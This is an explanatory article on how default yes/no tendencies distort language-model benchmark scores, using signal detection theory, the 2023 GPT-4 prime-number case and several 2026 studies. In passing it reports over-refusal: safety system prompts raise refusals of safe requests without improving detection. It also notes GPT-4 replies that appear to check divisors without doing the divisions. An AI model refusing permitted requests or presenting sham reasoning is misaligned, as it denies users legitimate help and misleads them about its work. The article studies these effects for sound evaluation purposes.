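# How default "yes" and "no" answers distort tests of language models

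## What a yes/no score measures, and the prime-number test that misled

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by repeating that step. Researchers test what a model knows or how it behaves with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the replies. Many benchmarks accept only yes or no, for questions such as "Is this number prime?", "Is there a refrigerator in the picture?" or "Does this conclusion follow from these premises?"

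Yes/no questions are popular because they are easy to mark. The marker only has to check which of the two permitted answers the model gave. With free text, someone has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem of the field. The best automatic tools for deciding this are themselves language models.

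But allowing only two answers creates its own problem. A student who answers "true" to every question on a true/false exam gets a score that depends entirely on how many true statements the examiner included. Language models sometimes behave much like this student, leaning towards "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to the question. Their scores then rise or fall with the proportion of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

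### Reading the answer

To run a yes/no test, the tester puts each item into a template ("Is 17077 a prime number? Answer Yes or No"), sends it to the model, converts the output to a yes or a no, and compares that with the answer key. The conversion is not trivial, and there are two common ways to do it.

One way to score a yes/no question is to let the model write a reply and then read it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, checked whether each reply began with Yes or No. GPT-4's first token (a unit of text, such as a word or part of one) was one of those two words 95.67% of the time, and the researchers classified the rest by hand. Replies are often messier. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models agree with people, only 67% of replies opened with yes or no. For the rest, a small program searched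 the first eight words of each of the first three sentences for a yes or a no, then looked for phrases such as "I agree" or "I don't think so", and dropped any reply it still could not classify. A second language model checked 100 of the harder cases and agreed with the program on 95 or 96 of them, which is decent. Dropping replies could still bias the results. If a model hedges more on items whose correct answer is no, yes-items will make up a larger share of the remaining items than the test's designers intended.

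The other way skips the writing. The tester looks at the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and takes the larger as the answer. If an answer takes several tokens, the tester adds up their log-probabilities, which handicaps long answers, but "yes" and "no" are usually one token each. Some researchers keep the numbers instead of just the winner. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) scores an item whose correct answer is yes by

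p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)),

and an item whose correct answer is no by the same fraction with p(No) on top. So a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 earns 0.75 of a point when yes is right and 0.25 when it is wrong. The attraction is that the printed word hides how close the call was.

Which method a tester uses depends largely on the kind of model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), testers more often compare probabilities for models fresh from their first training on raw text, which do not yet answer in a set format, and normally read the generated text for finished assistants. Sometimes testers can only read the text because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the probabilities.

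*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows that the two readings can disagree badly. The paper tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes pictures as well as text, on questions of the form "Is there a {object} in the image?", half of which have the answer yes. The model's vocabulary contains several entries each for "yes" and "no": capitalised or not, with a leading space or without. Over 9,000 questions, the model produced only the capitalised entries with a space. One scoring rule instead compared the lower-case entries without a space. On the hardest 3,000 questions, that rule raised the share of answers read as yes from 45.2% to 76.0%. Accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, fell from 83.1% to 69.9%, although the model's answers had not changed.

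With a model that had a different vocabulary, the same lookup turned every answer into a yes, and a longer list of LLaVA tokens turned every answer into a no. Searching the decoded text could also fail. For InstructBLIP, the search found yes on every item because the text did not begin with the answer. An apparent lean toward yes or no can therefore come from the scoring code, so the first check is to look at some raw replies.

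### What a default answer earns

Suppose the scoring works. Every item has a correct answer, yes or no. The *label base rate*, r, is the share of items in the test whose correct answer is yes. The model's performance then comes down to two numbers. Its *hit rate* is the share of yes-items to which it says yes. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of no-items to which it also says yes. If every reply counts as one or the other, then

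accuracy = r × hit rate + (1 − r) × (1 − false alarm rate).

The first term covers the yes-items, which are a fraction r of the test and which the model gets right at its hit rate. The second term covers the no-items, which the model gets right unless it raises a false alarm.

Doctors will recognise this identity from tests for disease. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives it with sensitivity as the hit rate, specificity as one minus the false alarm rate, and prevalence as r. *Mind your prevalence!* describes accuracy as an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence. In a test of a language model, the person who assembled the test chose those weights.

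A model's *answer prior*, or default answer, is whatever tendency towards yes or no does not come from the content of the item. The extreme case is a *constant responder*, a model that gives the same answer to every item. Its hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, both 1 if it always says yes and both 0 if it always says no. Putting some values into the identity gives:

| Behaviour | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
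|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Hit rate 95%, false alarm rate 60% | 67.5% | 84% | 95% |
| Hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model in the bottom row is clearly the best, but it comes third on a test made up only of yes-items (r = 1). On such a test a yes is never wrong, so accuracy equals the hit rate, and a model that always says yes scores the same as a perfect one. A half-and-half test removes the constant responder's advantage, but a model can still score 50% by always saying yes, always saying no, or answering at random. Telling these apart requires looking at the two rates separately.

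The same problem affects questions that have no answer key. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), on moral, social and political questions in six languages, points out that a yes/no score mixes a model's judgment with its way of answering, and that the mixture can differ by language.

### GPT-4 and the 500 primes

The best-known case in which a default answer was mistaken for a change in ability dates from the summer of 2023. It involved two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that newer models replaced long ago, so it doesn't show what current systems can do with prime numbers. The case is still useful because three different sets of numbers led to three different conclusions about the same two versions.

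In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. They prompted the models to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the June version had also stopped showing its reasoning, "for reasons that are not clear".

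The primes came from Zhang and colleagues, who had a good reason for using only primes. They wanted to study how models defend wrong answers. A model that wrongly calls a prime composite tends to offer a factorisation, and a factorisation is easy to check. For that purpose a single correct answer is convenient. As a measure of skill it is hopeless, and their own results hint at why. Asked directly, GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 primes wrong. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, it got 37 wrong. The hit rate went from 25.2% to 92.6%, and a list of primes cannot show how much of that was better arithmetic and how much was a change of default. (Nor was GPT-4's default "no" across the board. On 500 questions about whether a US senator with a certain state and college had ever existed, where the correct answer was always no, GPT-4 got 435 wrong.)

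Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, tested the models on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. They generated 500 composites, each the product of two primes, in the same range as the original primes (1,000 to 20,000). They excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

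GPT-4's hit rate and false alarm rate had therefore both fallen from near 1 to near 0, meaning that it had switched from almost always answering yes to almost always answering no. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability. In one of the replies they read, the March version listed every prime it would need to try as a divisor of 19997, then said that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions. Kapoor later suggested to Scientific American that the data OpenAI used for further training might have contained fewer primes after March, which would have shifted the default from yes to no. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the data.

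Chen and colleagues then revised their test. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn uniformly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The gap shrank, but it did not go away:

| GPT-4 on the revised test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime (hit rate) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites called prime (false alarm rate) | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

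The rates follow from the paper's breakdown of the answers. For March, the identity gives 84.1% because one composite received neither answer. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The paper prints 99.7% because of an error in adding 49.9 and 48.8.

### Why the three tests disagree

Every number in the test was prime (r = 1), so the score measured only the hit rate, and a change in the default answer looked like a collapse of ability.

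The March version called nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, but only 29.4% of the composites in the revised test. The results differ because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 11,401 (67%) are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor drew theirs from the roughly 900 (5%) that have no prime factor below 30.

A person could answer by looking only at the last digit, rejecting even numbers and multiples of 5 and calling everything else prime. They would get every prime and about 67% of random composites right, but all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. They would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version got 97.6% of the primes, 70.4% of the random composites and almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites right, and it scored 84.0% on the revised test.

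So the March version probably noticed easy factors and otherwise defaulted to "prime". This is an inference from totals, and a model could reach the same totals another way, but the replies that Chen and colleagues print are consistent with it. The March version correctly rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5. It called 4323 prime after wrongly stating that dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder (3 × 1441 = 4323).

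The claim that the March version only pretended to check is too strong for at least some replies. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers and judged it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. In a second run on 19997, the model wrote out a quotient for every divisor it tried. But 19997 is prime, so a careful check and a default of "prime" would give the same answer. They would give different answers on the hard composites, which the March version got wrong almost every time.

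"Equally awful" is also too strong once the test includes ordinary composites. The March version could tell many of them from primes, and the June version could tell hardly any. The step-by-step instruction seems to account for most of the difference. Without it, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. With it, the March version rose to 84.0%, while the June version stayed at 51.1% and its replies averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which later and cheaper training can alter. The June version's very short replies look like a change in behaviour, but that change would still have broken any product built on the March version's step-by-step answers.

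The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. In the paper's example, the reasoning correctly concluded that 17077 is prime, but the answer still counted as wrong because it began with "No". The June version put the reasoning first and the answer last, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some of that gain may come from moving the answer to the end, but accuracy alone does not show how much.

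Finally, the result depends on the choice to make half the test numbers prime. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. If the rates from the revised test held for numbers drawn at random from that range, the identity would give a score of about 73% for the March version and 89% for the June version. The two versions would score the same if roughly 24% of the numbers were prime, and the June version would score higher with any smaller share. The same models and prompt, tested on different numbers, could therefore have led to reports that GPT-4 had got much better at recognising primes.

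## Ability to tell yes from no, and preference for one answer

The ranking of the two GPT-4 versions depended on how many of the test numbers were prime, because accuracy reflects both how well a model tells primes from composites and how readily it says "prime". Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied people's eyesight and hearing. Their method for separating ability from preference, signal detection theory, dates from the 1950s. Its simplest form needs only the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

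### Evidence and a criterion

Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, studied how people detect a light signal against a uniformly lit background. Suppose a flash appears on only some trials, and the observer answers yes or no on each one. Someone who says yes at the slightest flicker will detect nearly every flash but also report many that never happened. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, therefore summarised such experiments with two probabilities, which correspond to the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

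The theory represents the evidence on each trial as a single number. Trials with a flash give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some trials without a flash give more evidence than some trials with one. The observer sets a *criterion*, the amount of evidence needed for a yes. The theory also applies to other yes-or-no judgments. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

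With a language model, yes-items take the place of trials with a flash. The evidence might be the log of p(Yes)/p(No), but the tester doesn't have to observe it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) uses signal detection theory to split up a performance score, without claiming that the theory describes what goes on inside a model.

If the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of item, and the two curves are equally wide, the two rates are enough to work out everything else. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Then

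d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures *discrimination*. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for yes-items and the average for no-items, and it is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model says yes on weak evidence if c is negative, and only on strong evidence if c is positive.

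The formulas follow from placing the yes-items' average at d′/2 and the no-items' average at −d′/2. The hit rate is the share of the yes curve above c, so its z is d′/2 − c. The z of the false alarm rate is −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second z from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

### Two models with the same d′

Model A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.40. Model B has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Both have a d′ of 1.53 (1.28 + 0.25 for A and 0.25 + 1.28 for B). Their criteria are −0.51 and +0.51, so A is as biased towards yes as B is towards no.

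On a test with equal numbers of yes-items and no-items, both models score 75%. If 80% of the items are yes-items, A scores 84% and B scores 66%. If only 20% are yes-items, the scores swap. On the test with 80% yes-items, always answering "yes" would score 80%, well above B's 66%, even though it shows no ability to tell yes from no and B does have some.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair of models like this on When2Call, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls an outside tool when it should and only then. The small open models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on yes-items and accuracy on no-items) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have. Phi called it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have. The nearly identical scores don't show that, to do better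 on this benchmark, Gemma would have to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

### The best criterion depends on the items and the costs

So is A's lean a fault? It depends on the items. Measure the evidence x from the midpoint. For two equally wide bell curves, the height of the yes curve at x divided by the height of the no curve comes to e^(d′x). Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds that an item is a yes-item are r/(1 − r), where r is the label base rate. Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking:

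odds of yes = r/(1 − r) × e^(d′x).

A model gets the most items right if it says yes whenever these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms, that means saying yes whenever

x > ln((1 − r)/r) / d′.

When r = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is the midpoint. When r = 0.8 and d′ = 1.53, the best criterion is about −0.90 and would give a score of 85.1%, so A's 84% is already close to the best possible with its discrimination. A's actual criterion would be optimal for a test with about 69% yes-items, and B's for one with about 31%.

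Because d′ is in the denominator, weaker models should lean further toward one answer. At r = 0.8, a model with a d′ of 0.5 does best with a criterion of −2.77, which means saying yes to more than 99% of the items. It can therefore be sensible for a model that can barely tell the items apart to give almost always the same answer, provided that this default is the more common correct answer on the test.

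The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm is k times as bad as a miss, the numerator increases by ln k. On a half-and-half test where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is −0.90, the same as on a test with 80% yes-items and equally bad errors. Whether a lean is an error therefore depends on the set of items and the relative harm of each mistake. A test with equal numbers of each answer, marked by accuracy, treats both answers as equally common and both errors as equally bad, so a model that leans towards yes because real questions of that kind usually have the answer yes will lose points on it.

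Models can also adjust to a base rate they are told, but only imprecisely. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. By the odds formula, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for every text between the two conditions. In the versions that had only initial training, they rose by just 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six finished assistants overshot, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93, partly because assistants give more extreme probabilities in general. The exact wording also mattered, as naming the human share first cut one model's rise from 10.65 to 5.61.

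The same experiment tests whether criterion and discrimination move separately, and shows that they do so only approximately. Changing the stated share moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. The average change in d′ was 0.14, in no consistent direction, but in 28 comparisons the change was too large to attribute to chance.

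Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar for refusals. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, then varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) for 13 models. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and differed between models, so a safety prompt that raises the refusal rate may not make a model better at recognising danger. The three proprietary models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, received only about 30 requests each because they cost more to run, so their individual figures are rough.

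### Where d′ can mislead

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but you can't tell from a single pair of rates whether they are. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend checking this with graded ratings. Cacioli ran a version of this check on three models answering trivia questions, using the average log-probability of each answer as the rating and measuring how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope of z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) as the criterion moves is 1 when the widths are equal. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, the lowest being 0.52.

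With a slope of 0.6, the same model could have a hit rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 10% under a strict criterion, or 80% and 40% under a looser one. The formula gives a d′ of 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, although only the criterion has changed. Cacioli's task was not a yes/no test, so his slopes may not carry over, but small differences in d′ are weak evidence of a difference in ability when the models' preferences for yes or no are very different.

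d′ is also unstable when a model gives almost the same answer every time. In the revised prime-number test, the June version of GPT-4 called 12 of 500 primes and 1 of 500 composites prime. Its d′ was about 0.9, which is respectable for a model with 51.1% accuracy, but that estimate depends on only 13 yes answers. With no false alarms, d′ would have been infinite. One correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each number of items. With that correction, the June version's d′ is 0.79, and it would have been 1.13 if the model had judged the one remaining composite correctly.

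Both d′ and c also depend on the test items. The March version of GPT-4 had a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.7 on the revised test. It called nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites without small factors prime, and on these its d′ fell almost to zero and its c to roughly −2. The model and its default were the same, but harder no-items look more like yes-items, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. Dong and colleagues conclude that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable.

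Their own test avoids this by using a rule to compute how much a tool would help in each situation. A humidifier, for example, improves a very dry room by two steps and makes a dangerously wet one two steps worse. They fit each model's share of yes answers against that score, so the correct answer changes from no to yes at zero for every model. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine (with any step-by-step reasoning mode off), 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero, +2.18 and −1.10.

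### What other scores do with a constant responder

Papers on language models use several other summaries of the same counts. This is how they treat the two example models and the two constant responders when 80% of the items are yes-items:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 66% | 80% | 20% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.50 | 0.40 | undefined | undefined |
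| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.86 | needs scores | needs scores |

F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are right. Because it ignores correct rejections, it scores a constant "yes" almost as high as model A. Even on a test with equal numbers of yes and no items, saying yes every time gives an F1 of 0.67. A constant "no" gets zero, though swapping the names of the two answers would swap those scores.

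The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the answer key, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A constant responder's answers don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero, and software usually reports 0. That is a reasonable score for a constant responder, but the measure still depends on the label base rate, r. It equals J × √[r(1 − r)/(q(1 − q))], where q is the share of items to which the model says yes. A scores higher than B in the table because A says yes to 80% of items, which happens to match the share of yes labels in the test.

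Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank models in the same order. Neither depends on r. A model that always gives the same answer has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend both measures for choosing a judge, meaning a model that labels other models' responses. If two models break a rule at rates 10 percentage points apart, a judge with a J of 0.5 will on average report a gap of 5 points.

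In one of their examples, 8.3% of the responses are violations. A lenient judge misses fewer violations than a strict one but flags more innocent responses. Accuracy prefers the strict judge, 90% to 85%, and so does F1. Balanced accuracy prefers the lenient one, 0.81 to 0.75. (A judge that never reported a violation would beat both on accuracy, with 91.7%.)

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the test's mix of items, but not the effect of a model's preference for one answer. A model with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.80 has a d′ of about 1.49, close to that of A and B, but its balanced accuracy is under 0.60, compared with 0.75 for A and B. The choice of measure can also change which judge ranks higher, as in another example from Collot and colleagues. One judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other items. The other catches 20% and wrongly flags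 none. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, and Collot and colleagues agree that it is the better judge. But d′, with the correction for a rate of zero, is about 1.3 for the first judge and 2.4 for the second.

Which judge is better depends on whether the tester can adjust the criterion. If the criterion is fixed, J describes how useful the judge's labels will be. If the judge also produces a score and the tester can move the criterion, the very cautious judge is probably more useful.

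The area under the ROC curve uses such scores. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen yes-item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no-item. (The 0.86 in the table assumes equally wide bell curves.) If a model always gives the same answer and only its final answers are available, connecting the known points gives an area of 0.5. With the probabilities behind the answers, the area can be anything from 0 to 1, because a model that always says yes may still give yes-items the higher probability.

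Laubrock used log-odds to separate the models' ability to tell texts apart from their preference for one answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave more than 95% of the texts the same answer, but the texts could still be ranked by their log-odds. The ranking was often backwards, with human texts getting higher odds of being AI-written than AI texts. A preference for one answer can't cause this, because it shifts the odds for every text equally.

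### 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) proposes a stricter summary called the competence floor. Its benchmark has 14,320 short prompts built from 15 templates, covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. One valid pattern infers "Savir might be at the party" from "Savir is probably going to be at the party." An invalid one infers that Savir and Ashwin will probably both come because each of them probably will. If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is only 36%.

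Each inference appears with a plain question and a negated one, which reverses the answer in the key:

| | "Is it true that …?" | "Is it false that …?" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | yes | no |
| Invalid inference | no | yes |

Hasan and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the two cells where the correct answer is yes, and separately over the two where it is no. The floor is the lower of these averages. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, one that answers by coin flip scores 0.5, and one that is always correct scores 1.

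The study tested 29 models, mostly open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, plus a few larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, which newer versions have since replaced. It took the first token of each reply as the answer and recorded anything other than yes or no as "uncertain", which counted as wrong. Step-by-step reasoning was switched off where a model allowed it, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models were set to their lowest reasoning level. The results therefore describe quick answers and are a poor guide to what the same models do with time to reason, given how much the step-by-step instruction changed GPT-4's scores on primes.

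Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. These six show the range, with d′ calculated here from the averaged cells:

| Model | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Overall accuracy | Floor | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 37.2% | 81.8% | 0.675 | 1.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 87.0% | 24.8% | 75.6% | 0.570 | 1.08 |
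| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 43.5% | 50.4% | 54.4% | 46.3% | 0.469 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3% | 8.7% | 34.9% | 94.2% | 55.6% | 0.218 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 54.8% | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 41.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 0.001 | – |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly every question, which its 54.8% accuracy doesn't show. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither answer 61.5% of the time, so its scores mostly measure failure to follow the format. In three of the four families with several sizes, larger models tended to have a weaker preference for one answer, though the decrease was never steady. In the fourth, DeepSeek, the preference grew with size.

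The models' lean towards yes or no also varied with the inference. When the question was whether "probably" implies "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards yes. On the party example with two guests, 13 leaned towards yes and 16 towards no. Qwen3 14B always rejected that inference when the premises were about two people at one activity, but only 4% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. This is hard to explain if each model has a single fixed default. Changing the names or the activity made little difference for most models.

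### The wording of the negated questions

Accuracy over all models varied little across the five plain phrasings, from 67.6% to 71.4%. Four of the negated phrasings scored between 48.8% and 58.4%, and the fifth, "Does it not follow that …?", scored only 29.2%.

Hasan and colleagues then compared "Is it incorrect that …?" with "Is it not correct that …?", and "invalid" with "not valid". Models scored 33.6% on the versions with "not" and 52.3% on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 78.5% without "not" to 17.5% with it, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

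A score of 17.5% on a yes/no question is too low to be the result of guessing, which suggests that the model judged the inference and then answered a different question. In ordinary English, someone who thinks Savir might come will answer yes to "Is it not correct that Savir might come?", but the answer key counts "no" as correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and their comparison is good evidence that it matters. But the ambiguity also means that the negated cells partly measure how a model reads idiomatic English.

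The key has another problem that they don't discuss. Suppose that Savir *might* be at the party. It doesn't follow that he will probably be there, so "no" is a fair answer to "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" It also doesn't follow that his being there is improbable, but the key requires a "yes" to "Is it *false* that it is probable …?" A careful reasoner could answer "no" to both questions, since the premise settles neither.

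Gemma 4 31B's scores look like those of such a reasoner. It scored 100% after rounding on the questions about whether it is valid or invalid to conclude something, where the answer key is correct. On the "true/false", "correct/incorrect" and "probable/not probable" questions it scored 85%, 87% and 88%. Judging by the published averages, negated questions about invalid inferences make up roughly 13% of each set, so missing exactly those would give 87%. On the "follow" questions it scored 50%, which is what a model would get if it answered every plain question correctly and read every "does it not follow" as "does it follow". Totals can't prove that this happened, but the model's floor of 0.675 is probably due much more to the questions than to any weakness in logic.

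The plain questions have neither problem, and Hasan and colleagues also report a floor for those alone. By that measure, 10 models instead of 9 are above 0.5, but the strong models score much higher, with Gemma 4 31B rising to 0.977 and Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.870. Qwen3 0.6B falls to 0.030. So the finding that many small models lean heavily towards one answer still holds, but the low ceiling for the best models mostly disappears.

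### What the competence floor measures

The floor works well for detecting models that always give the same answer, but it works less well as a measure of competence because it also penalises models for favouring one answer. The model with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.80 has nearly the same d′ as models A and B, but its floor is 0.20 and theirs are both 0.60. Even a coin flip, which cannot tell yes from no, has a higher floor than this model, at 0.50.

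A model's floor is the lower of its accuracies on yes-items and no-items. It equals balanced accuracy (the average of the two) minus half the size of the model's bias, which Hasan and colleagues define as accuracy on yes-items minus accuracy on no-items. They report a strong negative correlation, −0.82, between the size of a model's bias and its floor. Much of that correlation would appear in any set of models, because the bias is part of the floor's definition.

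A floor above 0.5 guarantees some discrimination, since the hit rate must then be above one half and the false alarm rate below it. A model with a lower floor may or may not discriminate. DeepSeek-R1 32B discriminates better than Llama 3.1 8B, even though its floor is much lower (0.218 against 0.469). DeepSeek said yes to 94.75% of yes-items and got 78.2% of no-items wrong, counting its uncertain replies as errors, which gives a d′ of about 0.84. Llama's d′ is about −0.09, no better than guessing. Nearly all of DeepSeek's discrimination comes from the plain questions, where its d′ is about 1.3, compared with about 0.2 on the negated ones.

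These figures also depend on how uncertain replies are counted. Such replies made up 2.4% of DeepSeek's answers and 14.3% of Llama's. Counting them as wrong lowers the hit rate and raises the apparent false alarm rate, even though an uncertain reply is not a yes. If they were spread evenly over the items, excluding them would raise DeepSeek's d′ to about 1.1 and Llama's to about 0.3. It would also raise Llama's floor to about 0.55, moving the model from below chance to above it.

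## Agreeing with a statement, rejecting it, and saying "no"

The hit rate and the false alarm rate can show that a model leans towards one answer, but not why. Suppose a model answers "no" too often when asked whether contract clauses are valid. It might tend to reject any statement, favour the word "no" whatever it means in the question, or judge contracts too strictly. A model that says "yes" too often might judge contracts too leniently, or it might show *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

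To separate these, a tester has to distinguish the *answer word*, the "yes" or "no" that the model prints, from the *verdict*, which is whether the model accepts or rejects the statement. Usually "yes" accepts and "no" rejects. But "no" to "Do you disagree that the clause is valid?" accepts the statement that the clause is valid. Each tendency would therefore leave a different pattern in the answers to three questions about the same clauses:

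| Tendency | "Is the clause valid?" | "Is the clause void?" | "Do you disagree that the clause is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with statements | more "yes" | more "yes" | more "no" |
| Rejecting statements | more "no" | more "no" | more "yes" |
| Liking the word "no" | more "no" | more "no" | more "no" |
| Leniency about clauses | more "yes" | more "no" | more "no" |

A tester can detect leniency by asking about both "valid" and "void", because leniency pushes the two answers in opposite directions. The tester also needs something like the third question to distinguish a tendency to reject statements from a preference for the word "no" itself.

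A preference that comes from an item's content can easily be mistaken for an answer prior. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts, many about climate-related choices. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. On a test with equal numbers of both, the models would say yes 52% of the time and seem to have no lean. On a test with only new proposals, they would seem to have a strong default of "no".

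Preferring the status quo is not always a mistake. Someone presumably judged an existing plan worthwhile, and dropping it may have drawbacks. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, thinks favouring the status quo could be good for proven medical advice but bad for the climate.

### Acquiescence in people

Krosnick (1999), in the review *Survey Research*, compiles several measures of acquiescence, which survey researchers have studied for decades. Across 10 studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight studies, about 14% more people agreed with an assertion than picked the same view when they had to choose between two. Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10% and reports similar evidence for true/false and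 yes/no questions.

Even when experimenters asked no questions and just told people to guess which answers the experimenters had in mind, people guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

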